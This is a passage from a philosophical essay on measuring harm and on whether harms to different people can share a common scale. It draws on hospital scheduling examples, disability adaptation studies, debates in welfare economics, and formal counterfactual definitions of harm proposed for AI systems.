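| Ben | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | −2 × 0.5 = −1.0 |
| Total | −2.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Schedules B and C tie, so Jeremy would recommend both. A fuller version of the formula also multiplies by duration. If the discomfort lasts 5 days for each patient under B and 14 days for Ben under C, the totals are −5 and −14, and B is better.

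Jeremy's arithmetic gives every person's "very displeasurable" the value −2. One user enters the estimates for everybody, so that user has to compare Ana's displeasure with Ben's before the program runs. If Ana and Ben entered their own descriptions, the program would treat the same words as meaning the same thing for both. It would also count two people's mild displeasure as equal to one person's severe displeasure, and it could not give someone in agony a value below −2.

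The results depend heavily on these assumptions. Suppose that each unit of Ana's displeasure is really *w* times as bad as a unit of Ben's. Without duration, the totals become −1.6*w* − 0.5 for schedule A, −0.2*w* − 0.8 for B and −1.0 for C. With the same descriptions from the patients, C is best if *w* is greater than 1, B is best if *w* is between about 0.21 and 1, and A is best if *w* is lower.

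Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow Bentham's theory at least as well as a person, given the same data, because it calculates strictly and impartially. They abandoned the theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. Someone could accept this objection to adding up harms across people and still measure each harm by how it feels.

Their next program, MedEthEx, separates harm from preference. In one of its training cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because his religion forbids medicine. The program recommends that the health worker accept his decision, but it still scores his death as a severe harm. It counts his wishes separately, as a matter of respect for autonomy. If harm were measured by preference, his wishes would help determine how large the harm was, and taking the antibiotic might harm him more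 than refusing it.

### Russell's machines that serve human preferences

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants machines to serve people's preferences without assuming that the machines already know what those preferences are. In an episode of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he describes a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport and then hears that her child is in hospital. A car built to pursue a fixed goal would keep driving to the airport. Russell wants the car to treat her instruction as one piece of evidence about everything she wants, and to ask before doing something she might object to.

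A person's behaviour would be the main source of evidence, but a machine has to interpret it with care. The Go champion Lee Sedol made losing moves against the program AlphaGo, and a machine that took him to be perfectly rational would conclude that he wanted to lose. Russell suggests starting with choices that are too easy to get wrong. If someone takes a thousand dollars over a lump of coal, a machine can safely infer that she prefers the money.

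Russell thinks a machine serving one person is the relatively easy case and that the real complications begin when a machine must act for many people. His book *Human Compatible* discusses people whose preferences differ in strength. Suppose Alice would accept a pinprick in exchange for a lollipop. The pinprick and lollipop might be worth −1 and +1 to her, or −1,000 and +1,000. She would behave the same way in both cases. Russell nevertheless suspects that comparing Alice with other people makes sense, and that people's scales differ but usually not by very large factors. He proposes that machines start with a broad range of guesses about each person's scale and learn more by observation, perhaps with help from neuroscience.

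This is a reasonable research programme, but Alice's trades fit both scales equally well, so the machine can't use them alone to choose between the scales. It would also need other evidence, such as her expression or brain activity, and an assumption about how that evidence relates to the strength of a preference. If the evidence is weak, the designers' initial guesses will largely determine whose preferences count for more.

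### Harms that nobody feels and preferences that rest on mistakes

Suppose a hospital clerk shows photographs of Ana's body to his friends. She never finds out, and nothing in her life changes. On the experiential version, he hasn't harmed her. Hedonists usually reply that he has wronged her, and that this is enough to explain our outrage. They add that secrets tend to come out, so it is hard to imagine the case without imagining her distress. Those are fair points, but Scanlon's man with the false friends still seems worse off than a man with real ones, even if he will never learn the truth.

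The preference version easily counts showing the photographs as a harm, because Ana would very much want the clerk not to show them. Shiffrin can also count such harms, because she holds that a person's life includes more than what that person believes or experiences. But the preference version may count too much as harm. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train and hoping that she recovers from an illness. If she later dies and he never hears of it, his preference is frustrated, but her death is hardly a harm to him. A common response is to count only preferences about one's own life, which excludes the stranger's death but still includes the photographs. It is less clear whether parents' hopes for their children would count.

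Ana can't report a harm that she doesn't know about, so a hospital that accepts the preference version can't rely on a questionnaire alone. It would have to infer her objection from other things she has said or done.

A different problem is that people sometimes want what is bad for them because they have the facts wrong. Ben might beg for a later operation because he thinks the anaesthetic is far more dangerous than it is. The usual reply is to count what he would want if he knew the facts, as with the unwitting vegan, so the delay can harm him even though he asked for it. Ben may also lack facts about himself. Russell says he doesn't know whether he would like durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, because he has never tried it.

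Correcting for mistakes makes the preference version less attractive in one way, because someone other than Ben now has to work out what he would want and may be tempted to substitute what a sensible person ought to want. The risk is smaller if the correction concerns a specific error, such as the odds of dying under anaesthetic, and Ben can hear the right figure and answer again, but much greater if it concerns his whole outlook.

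Preferences can also be changed to benefit somebody else. Russell says that social-media algorithms built to maximise clicks do this by gradually moving people towards extremes where their clicks are easier to predict. Researchers still disagree about how large such effects are. But if harm is frustrated preference, a machine can reduce it either by giving people what they want or by getting them to want less, and nobody could tell from the total amount of harm which it had done.

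### People who have got used to hardship

People also come to want less without anyone manipulating them. The economist Amartya Sen made this a central objection to subjective measures. He argued that people in lasting poverty often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which 48.5 per cent of widowers but only 2.5 per cent of widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. Sen found it very unlikely that the widows, among the most deprived people in the region, were really so much healthier.

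Two processes could explain cases like this. In hedonic adaptation, a person's feelings recover after a change for the worse. In adaptive preference formation, she stops wanting what she can't get. The philosopher Jon Elster compares this second process to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from studies of disability. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for a paper published in 1999, and 54 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and his colleagues compared 29 people paralysed in recent accidents with 22 lottery winners and a comparison group of 22 other people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, against 3.82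 for the comparison group and 4.00 for the winners. The gap of nearly a point between the paralysed and comparison groups isn't small, though writers often cite the study as evidence that people adapt to almost anything.

These studies looked at people only after the change. In 2007, Richard Lucas used surveys that had interviewed the same people year after year, so he could compare their ratings before and after they became disabled. A German survey followed 679 people who acquired a long-term disability, for about seven years on each side of the event, and a British survey followed 272 for a shorter time. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large drop, and recovered little afterwards. Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee analysed the same British survey with a different statistical model and estimated that people recovered about 30 to 50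 per cent of the loss. Neither analysis supports complete adaptation, and the difference between them shows how much an estimate can depend on the model.

In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and his colleagues gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age and background. For a week, the devices prompted them at random moments to report their mood, rather than asking them to judge their lives overall. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy. Healthy people who were asked to imagine life on dialysis predicted a much worse mood than the patients reported.

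One reading of these results is that outsiders are mistaken. When healthy people imagine dialysis, they think about the machine and the needles, and forget that patients also have lunch with friends and watch television. They may also misjudge what a disability prevents. Shiffrin notes that being deaf is often a harm in a mostly hearing community, but might have been a much smaller one, or none, on nineteenth-century Martha's Vineyard, where many hearing people used sign language. If outsiders are mistaken, a hospital should believe the patients, and a disability weight based on outsiders' answers will be too high.

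The other reading is that insiders have lowered their expectations. A patient who calls her life "good" may mean good for someone on dialysis, in which case she is using the scale differently. Or she may use the word as she always did but have stopped wanting things she can no longer do. Dylan Smith and his colleagues found in 2006 that people who once had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen for waste, rated life with one as worse than current patients did. The former patients' ratings were closer to the general public's. They had lived with a colostomy and then without one, which might make them the best judges, though they could also have misremembered how they felt.

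The dialysis study supports the idea that outsiders are mistaken, at least about everyday mood, because people reporting how they feel at the moment have less reason to compare themselves with other patients. Lucas's results count against the simple explanation that people lower their standards until they are satisfied again, since their ratings would then have recovered. It seems most likely that both explanations are partly right, and that how much each contributes varies with the condition.

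If a person adapts to an illness so fully that it no longer makes her unhappy, it is no longer a harm on the experiential version, but it can still be one on the preference version. A dialysis patient may be in as good a mood as her neighbour and still badly want a transplant, which makes her kidney disease a serious harm on the preference version. That version has trouble only when the person also stops wanting what she lost. Rabenberg describes a genius whose brain injury leaves her with average intelligence and average wants. Nothing in her new life clashes with her will, but the injury still seems to have harmed her.

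Merely adaptive preferences are hard to identify, so it is hard to answer this objection by discounting them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes, who works on disability, warns against assuming that contented disabled people must have adapted to something bad. People also adapt to good and neutral circumstances, so treating disabled people's contentment as a sign of adapting to something bad presupposes that disability makes life worse, which is the question in dispute. The widows' case is easier because doctors could have checked what they said against a medical examination, but no examination could show in the same way that a contented deaf person would be better off hearing.

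This problem matters in practice when people are ranked by their own ratings. Suppose a landlord has one repair crew and two flats without heating this weekend. A tenant who has lived through many cold winters rates the harm 2, and a new tenant who has always been warm rates it 8. If the landlord sends the crew to the tenant with the higher rating, the first tenant has to wait because years of cold have lowered her rating. A hedonist can say that the ranking of harms is correct if she really does suffer less this weekend, but that she should still come first because she has been worse off for years. However, the tenants' ratings of this weekend's cold don't show how well off they are.

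## The case that harms to different people share no common scale

A sceptic about interpersonal comparisons denies that harms to different people can be measured on a common scale. On this view, the landlord who sends his repair crew to the tenant with the higher rating wrongly assumes that her 8 and her neighbour's 2 are amounts of the same thing. The sceptic accepts that Ana can judge that schedule A is worse for her than schedule B, and perhaps how much worse, and that Ben can do the same for himself, but holds that nothing fixes how many of Ana's units equal one of Ben's. It would then be a mistake for the hospital to ask which of them a schedule harms more, however carefully it measured the harms. Most economists accepted some version of this view for much of the twentieth century.

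### From Jevons to a theorem

The economist William Stanley Jevons gave an early version of the argument in *The Theory of Political Economy*, first published in 1871. He wrote that, for all we know, one mind might feel everything a thousand times more strongly than another, and that nobody could ever discover the difference if the ratio were the same for every feeling. For example, a worker weighs, within her own mind, the tedium of another hour against the pleasure of another hour's pay. If both feelings were a thousand times stronger, she would still go home at the same time. More than a century later, Narens and Luce (1983) thought that economists had made only modest progress on the problem.

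Lionel Robbins made the sceptical view standard with a 1932 essay. Ana and Ben can each observe their own satisfactions by introspection, but not the other's, so Robbins concluded that there was no way to compare them. An economist therefore could not claim, as a matter of science, that a pound gives more satisfaction to a poor man than to a rich one.

The formal version relies on what people choose. In modern economics, a utility function is a set of numbers that represents a person's preferences, with higher numbers for the options she prefers. If we know only how she ranks the options, any numbers in the right order will do. Choices between gambles reveal more. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways, some utility function represents them so that the value of each gamble is the average of the values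 of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. But this function is not the only one. If *u* represents her choices, so does

*a* + *b* × *u*

for any number *a* and any positive number *b*. Temperature scales are similar. To turn Celsius into Fahrenheit, we multiply by 1.8 and add 32, and both scales describe the same weather.

Suppose Ana's and Ben's ratings of the three schedules also represent their choices between gambles, with higher numbers for worse options. Ana rates A, B and C at 8, 2 and 0. She should then be indifferent between B and a gamble with a one-in-four chance of A and a three-in-four chance of C, because a quarter of 8 is 2. Multiplying all her numbers by 0.4 gives 3.2, 0.8 and 0, and a quarter of 3.2 is 0.8. Both sets of numbers imply the same choices.

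| | Schedule A | Schedule B | Schedule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 6 |
| Ana's numbers × 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| New total | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6 |

Schedule C has the lowest total harm with the original numbers, and B has the lowest after the change. C has the lowest total if we multiply Ana's numbers by more than a half, B if the factor is between a third and a half, and A if it is below a third. No choice either patient could make would show which factor is right. Russell's Alice, who would accept a pinprick for a lollipop, was a small example of the same problem.

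The sceptic's full argument has four steps:

1. The only evidence about a person's utility is what she chooses.
2. Her choices fix her utility function only up to a positive scale factor and an added constant.
3. A comparison between two people is meaningful only if it stays true whichever of the permitted functions we use for each of them.
4. "Schedule A harms Ana more than schedule C harms Ben" is true with some of the permitted functions and false with others, so it isn't meaningful.

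The second step is a theorem, at least for people whose choices are consistent enough. The first and third steps are philosophical claims, and most of the replies are objections to one of them.

### Which decisions need which comparisons

As with Unruh's woman and man, saying who is better off requires level comparability, and saying whose loss is larger requires unit comparability. Greaves and Lederman (2016) give an example of each in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*. The first is that they are better off than the average slave in ancient Rome was, which compares levels. The second is that a man who gives $5 to a charity that buys mosquito nets loses far less than a child in a malarial region can expect to gain, which compares units.

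Either kind of comparison is possible without the other. If everyone's utility has the same scale factor but each person's has a different unknown constant added to it, we can compare losses but not how well off people are. If we can only rank everyone's situations in a single order from worst to best, we can tell who is better off but generally not whose loss is larger.

Different rules for making decisions need different comparisons.

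| Rule | Comparability it needs |
|---|---|
| Prefer one schedule to another if it is better for every patient | Neither |
| Choose the schedule with the smallest total harm | Units |
| Help whoever is worst off | Levels |
| Count a loss for more if the person is worse off | Units and levels |

Ranking schedules by their totals doesn't require level comparisons, because adding 40 to all of Ana's numbers raises every schedule's total by 40 and doesn't change the ranking. The same change could make Ana the worst-off patient instead of Ben, so a rule for helping the worst off does require level comparisons.

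Ranking harms requires units because a harm is a loss, *u*′ − *u*, where *u* is Ana's utility after an event and *u*′ is her utility at the baseline. If we rescale her utility, the harm becomes

(*a* + *bu*′) − (*a* + *bu*) = *b*(*u*′ − *u*).

The constant *a* cancels out, so we don't need to know whether Ana is better off than Ben. We do need to know how her factor *b* relates to his, because otherwise either harm could be the larger. Levels alone are enough only in a special case, where Ana was better off than Ben before they both suffered a loss and is worse off than him afterwards. Her loss must then be larger, because she started above his original level and ended below his final one.

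The first rule in the table needs no comparisons between people, but it can't choose a schedule for the hospital. Ana's order of preference is C, B, A and Ben's is A, B, C, so no schedule is better for both of them than another. This is part of a general difficulty that Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951. With three or more options, no rule for turning people's separate rankings into one overall ranking can meet four conditions: it works for any preferences people might have, it ranks one option above another if everyone does, it ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two, and it doesn't simply follow one person's preferences. Amartya Sen later showed that knowing people's choices between gambles doesn't help if their utilities still can't be compared.

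*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) surveys the standard assumptions about utility and finds that rules meeting Arrow's conditions exist only if we can compare people's utility in some way. We could compare levels, units, or positions relative to a shared zero, such as the line between a pleasant state and an unpleasant one. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) argues that the old claim that social choice requires comparisons of welfare is false on a narrow reading but holds on a broader one. A hospital that decides by lottery or order of arrival doesn't need to rank harms.

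The same choice of rule arises for machines that would act for a whole society. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, define an aligned system as one that maximises a measure of social welfare, which could be the average of everyone's utility or the utility of the worst-off person. The measures we can use depend mostly on how far we can measure and compare utilities. They have everyone report utilities between the same minimum and maximum, but point out that this doesn't make the reports comparable. Nor does the hospital questionnaire's 0-to-10 scale make different people's ratings comparable.

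### Comparisons that seem obvious

One reply to the sceptic is that some comparisons are plainly true. Greaves and Lederman take it as a fact that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and by more than a child gains from an extra scoop of ice cream. It is hard to believe that this comparison is meaningless because we could multiply the child's utility by a million.

A sceptic can say that our confidence may really come from comparing the queen's wealth and freedom with the slave's, or from the view that slavery is unjust. That explanation seems incomplete, since people can think a punishment is just and still see that the prisoner is worse off than his guard.

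This reply is better aimed at the first step of the argument, that only choices are evidence. Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, agrees with the sceptic that if all our information about well-being came from people's preferences, we could not compare different people. But he thinks this shows that some of our information comes from elsewhere. The reply is persuasive, but it helps the hospital less than it might seem to, because we can be sure that the slave was worse off than the queen without having any idea whether Ana's delay is worse than Ben's.

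In *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, Coakley treats the problem as one about what we can know, and denies that comparisons are impossible. Jevons's argument fits this view, because saying that one mind might feel everything a thousand times more strongly than another assumes that such a difference makes sense. His argument therefore shows, at most, that we could never find out the ratio between two people's feelings. Concluding that there is no ratio requires a further claim, such as that a difference nobody could detect isn't real.

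The sceptic also has trouble limiting the doubt to comparisons between people. If all of Ana's feelings became twice as strong overnight, and her memories of earlier feelings changed to match, her choices would look the same as before, so a consistent sceptic would also have to doubt whether Ana's pain this week is worse than her pain last week. Greaves and Lederman note a related problem for measuring well-being by preferences. A person's basic preferences can change during her life, and it isn't clear which of them should determine how well her life went.

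### Imagining another person's life

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people compare themselves with others by imagining what it would be like to be them. They have to imagine having the other person's tastes as well as his circumstances. List gives the example of Marmite, a salty yeast spread that many British people love and others find revolting. To judge how bad a Marmite sandwich is for her guest, someone who loves Marmite has to imagine eating it with his tastes rather than her own.

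In 1955, Harsanyi supported this with a principle about evidence. He argued that if two people behave alike in every way we can observe, it is bad science to suppose that one of them secretly feels more than the other. On this view, we have no reason to believe in Jevons's thousandfold difference, even though we can't disprove it.

The principle is reasonable for two people who are alike, but Ana and Ben have different illnesses and gave different ratings, so the hospital needs to know what those differences mean. It can't learn this from imagination alone. If Ana imagines Ben's pain, she has to decide how intense to make it, and if she imagines it as strongly as she would feel it, she assumes a common scale without having discovered one.

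Harsanyi's idea also led to a theory of well-being based on extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. Such a preference ranks one person's situation against another's. If Makena also has preferences between gambles on such lives, they give her a single utility function that covers both people, and so a common unit.

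Greaves and Lederman think such preferences make sense, though some philosophers doubt it because Makena could not possibly be Laurence. A deluded man called Heimson can believe that he is David Hume, and we understand what he believes even though he couldn't possibly be Hume. If a belief about who one is makes sense, so does a preference about who one is. It doesn't matter that nobody can act on such a preference, since a sick person can prefer to be well even when she can do nothing about it.

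They find it a more serious problem that people may have different extended preferences. Harsanyi argued that these preferences don't really differ. He thought that if we described each life fully enough to include the causes of the person's tastes, such as genes and upbringing, everyone would rank the lives in the same way. Broome replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Suppose Olga values understanding more than money, and Neil the reverse. Even if Olga knows everything about how a banker comes to love banking, she may still prefer the life of an academic who loves academic work, because her own upbringing still affects her preferences.

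If extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them, and this raises problems like the ones Arrow found. Greaves and Lederman also show that the result can contradict itself. Suppose that Ana would rather live in town than in the country, and so would Ben. But everyone, including the two of them, would rather be Ana in the country than Ben in town, and would rather be Ben in the country than Ana in town. Then:

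- Ana is better off in town than she would be in the country, because she prefers it.
- Ana in the country is better off than Ben in town, because everyone agrees.
- Ben is better off in town than he would be in the country, because he prefers it.
- Ben in the country is better off than Ana in town, because everyone agrees.

Read from top to bottom, the list implies that Ana in town is better off than Ana in town, which is impossible. The case requires Ana and Ben each to reject the other's preference about the other's own life. Ana must think that if she were Ben, with Ben's love of towns, it would be better for her to live in the country. That is unusual but possible. For example, Olga might think so little of a banker's values that, if she had them, she would want them frustrated.

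A defender could rule out these cases by requiring fully informed and rational people to prefer whatever is in fact better. But if such people can still disagree about two lives when neither is better, a single disagreement makes those lives incomparable, and in a country of millions somebody will almost always disagree. If they can never disagree, the theory becomes circular, because what is better depends on what rational people prefer, and being rational depends on preferring what is better.

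These objections seem strong against the claim that extended preferences are what make one person better off than another. They are much weaker against the everyday practice Harsanyi started from. If Ben's well-being is already a fact of some kind, imagining his life is one way to learn about it, and people who imagine it differently may be wrong.

### Giving everyone's preferences the same range

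Someone who measures well-being by preferences might avoid imagination by scoring every person's best option 1 and worst option 0. Economists call this the zero-one rule. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence* (Sevilla, 2009) explains how to use gambles to score the options in between. If Ana is indifferent between keeping her present job and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of her best option and a 30 per cent chance of her worst, her job scores 0.7.

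Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, argues for the rule from a view of what well-being is, whereas most of its defenders have presented it as a fair way to treat people. Suppose that well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences, whatever the person feels. If Ana and Ben are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preference satisfied, and it makes no sense to ask which of them has less. The same reasoning applies at the top. Anyone who thinks that Ana's bottom could be lower than Ben's must have some other measure of well-being in mind. Hausman means each person's ranking of everything she has ever conceived of, not just the options in one decision, such as the hospital's three schedules.

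Hausman thinks that anyone who equates well-being with satisfied preferences must accept the zero-one rule, and that its results are a good reason to stop equating them. Suppose Ana reads a history of torture and learns of fates worse than any she had imagined. The bottom of her scale is now lower, so the two-week delay takes up a smaller part of the scale. By the rule, the delay now harms her less, although her joints hurt just as much. The rule also counts someone as worse off than a neighbour in the same situation merely because she can imagine something better.

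Sevilla adds the case of two men who each have their best option, one happy and the other depressed. Under the rule, they are equally well off. A natural reply is that the depressed man doesn't have his best option, since he would surely choose not to be depressed. But then the comparison depends on his state of mind, which looking only at choices was meant to avoid.

In a 1996 reply to Hausman, also titled *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub rejects his argument that the zero-one rule is the only way to compare satisfied preferences. She also argues that if we had to give up every theory of well-being that doesn't allow ethically acceptable comparisons, we would lose other plausible theories too. Even if she is right on both points, that doesn't make the rule more attractive. A hospital that used it would need some reason to think that everyone's full range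 is equally large, and Hausman's reason works only for people who think that feelings make no difference to well-being.

### When the evidence fits more than one answer

List accepts that the evidence does not settle comparisons between people, but denies that this makes them impossible. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a speaker of an unknown language who says "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part", and Quine thought that with enough adjustments elsewhere, both translations would fit everything the speaker ever says. People still manage to translate by choosing the simpler scheme and following established conventions.

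List distinguishes two claims that sceptics often treat as one. A comparison is underdetermined if the evidence is consistent with more than one answer. It is indeterminate if there is also no fact about which answer is right. Someone could accept that the comparison between Ana and Ben is underdetermined but deny that it is indeterminate, just as a historian may not know how many people died in an ancient battle without doubting that there is a correct number.

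Evidence other than choices doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose we measured facial expressions, heartbeats and brain activity perfectly and found that Ana and Ben react to the delay in exactly the same way. Ana could still feel ten times as much as Ben if each unit of her feeling produced only a tenth of the reaction. To rule this out, we have to assume that the same feeling produces the same reaction in everyone. Measuring how people react to a change from one situation to another would then give us comparable units.

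Some people think the assumption is true because feelings are states of the body or depend on them in a regular way. Others, like Harsanyi, accept it as good scientific method. A determined sceptic rejects it and says science gives us no reason to assume anything here. List shows that Harsanyi's position is coherent and that someone can adopt it without claiming to have refuted the sceptic.

The comparison with translation is less reassuring when people's interests conflict. Two people who translate "gavagai" as "rabbit" both benefit from having a convention, and it hardly matters whether another would have worked. But Ana and Ben have opposite interests in the choice of scale, since a factor of 0.4 leads to schedule B and a factor of 1 to schedule C. If simplicity is the only argument for a factor of 1, Ben can fairly ask why he should wait longer for the sake of a simpler theory.

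### Comparisons that rest partly on moral judgement

A moral argument might be a better answer to Ben. Robbins came close to this view. In 1938 he retold a story about a British official in India who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that they couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but didn't think scientific methods could resolve the disagreement. He thought political calculations should usually treat people as if they were equally capable of satisfaction, and he defended this as a moral assumption.

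List describes a more precise version. We can pick two states that matter morally, such as severe deprivation and having enough, and stipulate that moving from one to the other is the same gain for everyone. This stipulation and each person's choices between gambles together fix a common unit. Suppose losing the use of both hands counts as a loss of 20 units on Ana's scale and 8 on Ben's. If the hospital stipulates that this loss is equally bad for both, one of Ana's units equals 8/20 of one of Ben's. The factor is 0.4, and schedule B has the lowest total harm.

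People can disagree about which states to choose. If Ana is a pianist and Ben is a singer, she could reasonably say that losing her hands would be worse for her than for him, and that a state such as lasting severe pain would be an equal loss for both. Using that state, the hospital might get a different factor and choose a different schedule. But the argument is now about what people need and can expect of each other, which doctors and patients can discuss without knowing how to measure one mind against another.

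In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute many researchers' assumption that an AI system acting for several people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. They argue that combined preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable, and that even one person's values may not fit on a single scale. They would rather align each system with standards suited to its role, which the people it affects would negotiate and agree on. For a scheduling system, those standards could include how to weigh one patient's loss against another's.

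Their argument supports the middle view only indirectly. Someone could believe that harms to different people are perfectly comparable and still not want a machine to maximise combined preferences, because some preferences are cruel or because doing so might sacrifice a few people for many. Negotiation also has its own problem with measuring harm, because a patient who bargains well, or who can easily wait, may get a better unit for reasons unrelated to how much she is harmed.

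The hospital also risks circular reasoning if it gives Ana and Ben the same unit because it thinks they deserve equal treatment, then cites the resulting numbers as evidence that the treatment was equal. It can reduce this risk by settling the reference states before anyone knows which patients will benefit. The numbers then depend partly on a moral decision, but the patients' own preferences still determine how each schedule compares with the reference states.

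### What could settle the dispute

More data about choices could not settle how a harm to Ana compares with a harm to Ben, even if a machine recorded every choice Ana made in her life. Asking her for more precise ratings wouldn't help either, unless we had reason to think that she and Ben use the numbers in the same way.

We could learn more from studies of people's brains, or of how they use rating scales, but only by assuming something about how the measurements relate to well-being. Sevilla thinks the right assumption is that each type of evaluative attitude, such as being pleased with one's life, corresponds to a type of brain state. If scientists established such a correspondence, they could look for Jevons's thousandfold difference. They would first have to explain why they trusted the correspondence in people whose brains differ, since each person can check only her own case from the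 inside. Sevilla also leaves open whether anyone has a single overall attitude whose strength measures her well-being.

Even a complete science of feeling would not persuade someone who thinks well-being is only the satisfaction of preferences, because on that view feelings matter only if the person cares about them. But someone who measures harm by lost health or abilities already has a common unit, such as a year without the use of a hand, and has to answer the sceptic only when comparing different kinds of loss. So the dispute about scales depends partly on the older dispute about what makes a life go well.

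The hospital may not need to wait for either. Schedule C has the lowest total for any factor above 0.5, so people who disagree about whether Ana's units are worth 0.6 or 3 of Ben's can still agree on C. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) mathematically models approximate comparisons like this, which settle some rankings but not others.

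## How the baseline changes the amount of harm

Even with a common scale for Ana and Ben, the hospital can't say how much a schedule harms either of them until it chooses a baseline. Unruh's Freddie lost 99 units compared with his past but nothing compared with what would have happened anyway. Software that ranks harms therefore needs a rule for choosing the baseline.

Two groups of researchers have written definitions of harm for machines. One definition compares a machine's action with a default action, and the other compares a person's resulting well-being with a default level. Both use causal models, sets of equations for how events depend on one another, to work out what would have happened if somebody had acted differently.

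### Comparing with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the counterfactual account into a formula. They compare an action with a default action, such as giving a placebo or following a clinical guideline. If the person would have been better off with the default action, the harm is the size of the difference. If not, the harm is zero. When it is uncertain what would have happened, they average over the possibilities:

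harm = average of max(0, *U*\* − *U*)

Here *U* is the person's utility after the action, and *U*\* is the utility she would have had with the default action. The definition of benefit is the same, but with the two terms swapped.

An action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. A machine that simply maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues want machines to be more cautious, so they choose the action with the highest

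expected utility − λ × expected harm.

λ (lambda) is the machine's harm aversion. If it is 0, the machine chooses by expected utility alone. If it is 1, each extra unit of harm has to come with at least two extra units of benefit.

Harm aversion differs from ordinary caution about risk. Suppose Alice has money in the stock market, and an AI assistant can scale her investment up or down, cancel it, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that penalises uncertain returns never makes the trade, and may cancel the investment, because it penalises market swings that would have happened anyway. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against a default of leaving the investment alone, never lowers her expected return.

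The same approach can affect the choice of dose for a medicine. Richens and colleagues used a statistical model of trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. They estimate that a dose somewhat lower than the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90 per cent and the drug's effect by only 2 per cent.

### Comparing with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, which they expanded in 2026, use a default utility instead. This is a level of well-being, *d*, that serves as the standard for the person in that situation. If an action causes an outcome with utility *u*, and a different action could have led to an outcome with utility *u*′, then

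harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*).

To calculate the harm, we take the default utility or the utility under the alternative, whichever is lower, and subtract the person's actual utility. If there are several alternatives, we use the one that gives the largest harm. If the action didn't cause the outcome, the harm is zero.

They illustrate this with a $100 restaurant bill where the usual tip is 20 per cent. The waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100, so the default is 0.2. If Alice has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because the most she could have left was $5. If she has $30, any tip of $20 or more causes no harm, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

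Beckers and colleagues also use a richer test of causation than the usual "but-for" test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Batman's heart attack fails the but-for test because the flaming cannonball would have killed him anyway. Their test allows us to hold some facts fixed as they actually were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, and if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death and harmed him.

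### Two treatments with the same death rate

In an example that both groups discuss, half of the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 20 per cent of patients die, but Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1.

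To count the patients each treatment harms, we assume that three facts about a patient are independent: whether she would survive untreated, whether Treatment 1 works on her, and whether Treatment 2 would kill her. Out of 1,000 patients, 500 would die untreated, and Treatment 1 doesn't work on 200 of these. Treatment 2 kills 200 of the 1,000, half of whom would have survived untreated. The table shows what would have happened to the patients who die.

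| | Deaths with Treatment 1 | Deaths with Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have lived untreated | 0 | 100 |
| Would have died untreated but lived with the other treatment | 160 | 60 |
| Would have died whatever the doctor did | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

Richens and colleagues use no treatment as the default action, so only the first row counts as harm. Treatment 1 harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms 10 per cent of patients.

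Beckers and colleagues set the default utility at being cured and consider every alternative. Of the 200 patients who die with Treatment 1, 160 would have lived with Treatment 2, so Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent. It doesn't harm the other 40, because nothing would have saved them and it did not interfere with the disease. Of the 200 who die with Treatment 2, 160 would have lived if the doctor had done something else. Treatment 2 also harms the other 40, because it killed them before the disease could, just as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could. That brings the share harmed by Treatment 2 to 20 per cent.

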